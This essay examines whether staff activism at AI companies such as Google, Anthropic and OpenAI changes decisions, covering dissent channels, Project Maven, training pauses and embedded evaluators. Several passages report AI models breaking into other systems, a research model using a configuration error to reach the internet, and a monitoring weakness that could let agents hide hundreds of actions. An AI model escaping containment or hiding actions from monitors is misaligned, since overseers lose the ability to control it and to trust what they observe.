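Directors, unlike people who sign a letter, answer to shareholders and courts for what a company does. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose. Their directors therefore have room to accept a delay for the sake of safety, but it is up to them whether to do so. Once a company is publicly traded, its managers must also be careful about discussing unreleased models with thousands of employees, because the news could move the share price.

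Some secrecy also protects the public. Openly discussing an unfixed security hole would help a thief, and revealing classified work can be a crime. But the managers who decide what is secret may be the ones disclosure would embarrass.

Managers also have staff on both sides of most disputes. If Google lets opponents of the Israeli army occupy an office, it can hardly remove supporters who do the same. A fair rule would cover conduct, such as blocking a corridor or threatening a colleague, whatever the cause. Staff could then check whether managers enforced it against protests the managers agreed with.

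A company's commitments to existing customers limit what it can concede to staff. HR NEWS cites an email from December 2020 in which a Google lawyer warned that Nimbus would be "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". By the time of the sit-ins, Google could not easily have restricted how Israel used its services. That difficulty was a good reason to refuse the protesters' demand in 2024, but also a reason to consult staff before bidding.

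Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to a joint slowdown. Two people told The New York Times that companies feared trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer of the July letter, raised the same problem. But the law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself or from asking Congress to make every company slow down. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed agreement. Staff who are told that antitrust law makes a slowdown impossible could ask whether their employer has checked with the department.

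### Telling a real channel from a nominal one

Before using an internal channel, an employee needs some idea of whether it will have any effect. A written answer with reasons is a good sign, because someone has to take responsibility for the decision. The answer also has to arrive while the company can still change its plans, and a reply to Turner would have been of little use after Google had signed.

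Governments have had formal channels for staff dissent for decades. American diplomats have been able to send objections through the State Department's Dissent Channel since 1971, and its rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations, lets an employee challenge its safety decisions before a panel that includes someone from a list the employee proposes. A senior official then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

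Staff should also be able to raise a serious concern with the board without going through the executive it is about. The quarterly briefings for directors that California's SB 53 requires are useful, but the company's officers prepare them. When about 20,000 Google employees walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, they asked for an employee representative on the board and didn't get one.

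Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, says he shared a memo about weak security with some of the company's directors and received a warning from the company for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says the document in question contained nothing sensitive. He also says the memo was a reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. Whichever account is right, colleagues who knew of the case had reason to hesitate before writing to a director.

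Written promises not to retaliate are worth little until someone has relied on them. The best evidence would be an employee who opposed something the leaders badly wanted and whose career didn't suffer. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke bluntly about the danger of AI while working at Anthropic, but their example is weaker evidence because their chief executive was saying similar things. Leaders can still threaten staff who use a well-designed dissent channel. In 2017 about 1,000 American diplomats used the State Department's channel to object to President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and his spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

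The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Others may have done so since. But a policy doesn't show how a company handles concerns in practice, and no frontier AI company appears to publish regular figures on this. The German engineering company Siemens, which rebuilt its compliance system after a bribery scandal, reports each year how many cases it has received and how many people it has disciplined. An AI company could publish how many safety concerns its staff raised, how many it answered on time and how many led to a change, without identifying anyone.

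## How to tell whether staff action changed anything

Without published figures on how companies handle staff concerns, outsiders have to judge from what a company did and when. Organisers have a reason to claim credit for any welcome decision that follows a campaign, and managers have a reason to say they would have made it anyway. A claim that staff changed something is convincing if it passes four tests:

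1. The company changed a decision, and didn't just say that it shared the concern.
2. It changed the decision after the staff acted.
3. No other cause explains the change as well.
4. The change has lasted, and somebody can enforce it.

A concession may have been worth winning even if management later withdrew it, but staff can't take credit for a decision the company would have made without them.

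### Project Maven

The best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. The public learned of the contract in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) puts the number of signatures at 5,000 in May. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

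Staff have a strong claim to have changed this outcome. Within three months of the first protests, Google gave up work it had wanted. Gizmodo reported that Greene told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. Academics protested too, but in support of the employees. The claim is weaker for Google's decision that October to stop bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, but also that it lacked some required government certifications.

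Sundar Pichai had published those principles on 7 June, promising that Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. He added that the company would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. By December 2022, Google shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies.

In February 2025 Google dropped the promise on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Fourteen months later Google signed the classified contract despite objections from more than 600 employees.

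The petitioners got Google out of its Maven contract and won a promise to limit its weapons work, which lasted almost seven years. Nobody could have held Google to the promise. It was not in any employee's contract and no law required it, so Google could drop it by editing a web page. Palantir took over Google's work on Maven, and the Pentagon kept the project. Nine months after Google dropped the promise, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still cited Maven as a notable case of employees making Google back out.

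### What the companies did after July 2026

The July signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. By early December, the closest thing to this was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline may help in a crisis, but it doesn't give anyone a way to slow development.

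The companies changed more, but the security incidents of the same months explain some of the changes better than staff action does. OpenAI paused training in August, after the letter, but it did so in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives a second cause, early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have a critical level of hacking ability. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring, as a company worried about another break-in would.

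OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic less than two weeks before the pause began, but OpenAI would have known that its containment had failed even if he hadn't resigned.

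Comparing companies doesn't separate the effect of staff action from the effect of the break-ins. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the July signatures, and models from both had also broken into other organisations' systems. Google had fewer signers, no publicly known break-in and no announced training pause, which fits either explanation.

Staff can more plausibly take credit for the pledges on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry over the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

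But the incidents had also created a demand for outside scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, began an investigation inside Anthropic on 12 August, before Coxon left, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Coxon's resignation therefore can't have caused the investigation, although the July letter might have helped prompt it.

The White House accord of 29 September is less directly connected to staff action. Executives of six companies signed it, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a response to public concern and a sign that no regulation was coming for now. Coxon's post had added to that concern, but so had the break-ins and Amodei's essay.

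Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining is the hardest to explain. Amodei gave two main reasons: to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, prompted the decision. If that is right, the simplest explanation other than staff pressure fails. But Amodei had his own reasons for caution, and in June, before the staff letter, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes gives up money for safety and at other times is forced to act in ways that are not obvious.

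The delay also predates the essay and the Mills article. As the blog Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October. The blog's writer complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, but still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

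### Changes made and changes promised

The table separates what the companies had done by early December from what they had only promised.

| Commitment | Done | Still a promise or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Both pauses; stronger isolation and monitoring | Outside confirmation of some of the repairs |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Six METR employees inside the company | Comparable access for other evaluators |
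| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Agreements with four organisations for limited assessments | Employee-level access |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator at every signatory |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Start moved from November; dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work | A longer delay if security isn't ready in January; transfers of more than 100 other staff |
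| Anthropic's waiting period | Announced on 30 November | 14 days before it uses a new leading model in research to make later ones more capable |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | An outline of five principles | A bill |

The unconfirmed repairs are to weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The information about staff transfers at Anthropic comes from Amodei, whose account is summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also acknowledged that smaller-scale research had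 continued during the delay.

Anthropic has opened itself to outside evaluators more than other AI companies have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

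With this kind of access, METR estimated in its November report that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have measured this from public models alone. But Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

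The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that these are short pilots without access to the company's internal messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says he heard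 evaluators haggling with the company over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, "nobody had a good answer".

People also disagree about how big a change has to be to count. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Someone who shares that view could agree that staff caused the whole delay and still think they achieved very little.

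### Promises that a company can take back

Anthropic's safety policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped the pledge to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

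That exception applies in many of the situations the pledge was meant for, because a company is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and by Amodei's account rivals usually are. Nine months later Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway. This is some evidence that its leaders still take the danger seriously, but staff who wanted the delay could no longer point to a rule that required it.

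Google made its promise on weapons after a staff campaign, whereas Anthropic made its pause pledge voluntarily and still gave it up after less than three years. The company had already changed a smaller commitment. In 2023 it promised that before reaching its third level of safeguards it would define the fourth, including tests to warn that a model was approaching that level. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without those tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the change to this commitment, although a marked-up copy of the policy did.

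If a company can revise a safety policy alone, staff have only as much protection as its current leaders want to give them. The company can have good reasons to revise it, since rules written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. It is harder for a company to back out of a contract. When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, it gave them a release they could rely on in court.

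A law still binds a company that changes its mind, but the company can lobby to change the law. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the provision overriding state rules. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further.

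### Two studies of earlier activism

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, reviewed activism by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019. His cases include Maven, campaigns for an international ban on autonomous weapons, and efforts to make AI development safer. In one case, 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university they suspected of helping an arms company build autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not help build them.

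Belfield then took two lists of conditions from earlier scholarship, one for when experts persuade governments and one for when workers win concessions from employers, and checked how many applied. He concluded that activists had succeeded because they shared a culture and their skills were in short supply. But he chose his cases as illustrations, most were at least partial successes, and he did not check whether failed campaigns met the same conditions. The cases therefore can't show that these conditions caused the successes.

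Several of his expectations now look right. He thought demand for AI researchers might keep up with a growing supply, and judging by their pay, it has. Years before OpenAI's exit papers became public, he expected confidentiality agreements to keep limiting what staff could say. He also warned that a larger workforce might be less cohesive, and that people who wanted to work with armed forces might be more united than their opponents. By May 2026, six large technology companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

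Belfield's worst prediction was about staff's power to block military work. In an appendix, he treated employees, managers and the government as three parties who all had to agree before AI companies would widely help to build autonomous weapons, and he expected this to remain broadly true. Google's contract does restrict such weapons, but the company did not need its employees' agreement to take on classified work. Belfield also thought the sense of crisis around AI might fade as the subject became less new. He saw a growing number of graduates as the main threat to researchers' bargaining power, but AI itself now does part of the research.

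Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan built an archive of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020, mostly by searching news articles for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee". Twenty-five of the actions involved AI. They ranged from nine Google engineers refusing to build a security feature to strikes by Chinese food delivery drivers, whose work is controlled by algorithms. Ten were protests against particular contracts.

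Nedzhvetskaya and Tan used these cases to build a model of how a workplace handles harm from AI. In their model, somebody identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and staff who disagree may act together. They found that workers base their right to be heard on suffering the harm themselves, having made the product, or knowing the system better than outsiders do. They also argued that channels for dissent can't work properly if one institution controls them, and that outside arbitrators have to enforce the terms. The disputes over evaluators' access in 2026 support that argument.

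The paper was not designed to measure success, and its table of cases has no column for results. Where it does include a result, the cause is often unclear. In June 2020 about 250 Microsoft employees emailed the company to ask it to cancel its contract with Seattle's police. Microsoft ignored that demand but soon restricted police use of its facial recognition software. IBM and Amazon announced similar restrictions that same month, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so Microsoft might well have imposed its restrictions without the email.

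### Successes and failures that nobody hears about

Both studies rely heavily on events that became public. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that their archive favours actions that English-language newspapers covered. Seven American companies account for 58% of the archive. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan invited the public to add missing cases, but only about 5% of the entries came in that way.

The bigger gap is in objections that never reach a newspaper. Suppose staff at several companies raise 100 objections. Managers quietly accept 30, staff drop 50, and the other 20 become public campaigns, of which five succeed. A news archive would show a 25% success rate, although staff got their way 35% of the time. If managers had quietly accepted only five and staff had dropped 75, the archive would look the same, but the true rate would be 10%. Even a perfect count of public campaigns therefore isn't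 enough to determine whether staff succeed more or less often than they appear to.

People can influence a company without making an objection that could be counted. Managers may decide against a contract because they expect staff to revolt. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This claim flatters Anthropic, and he gives no figures, but if he is right, people can change a company by declining to join it.

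Interviews can recover some of what is missing. Belfield held anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats, and researchers could do the same with managers who gave way in private. Staff could also keep a dated record of their requests and the answers they got, and publish it once it can no longer harm anyone named in it. Historians would then also know about the failed efforts, which organisers and companies both have reasons not to mention.
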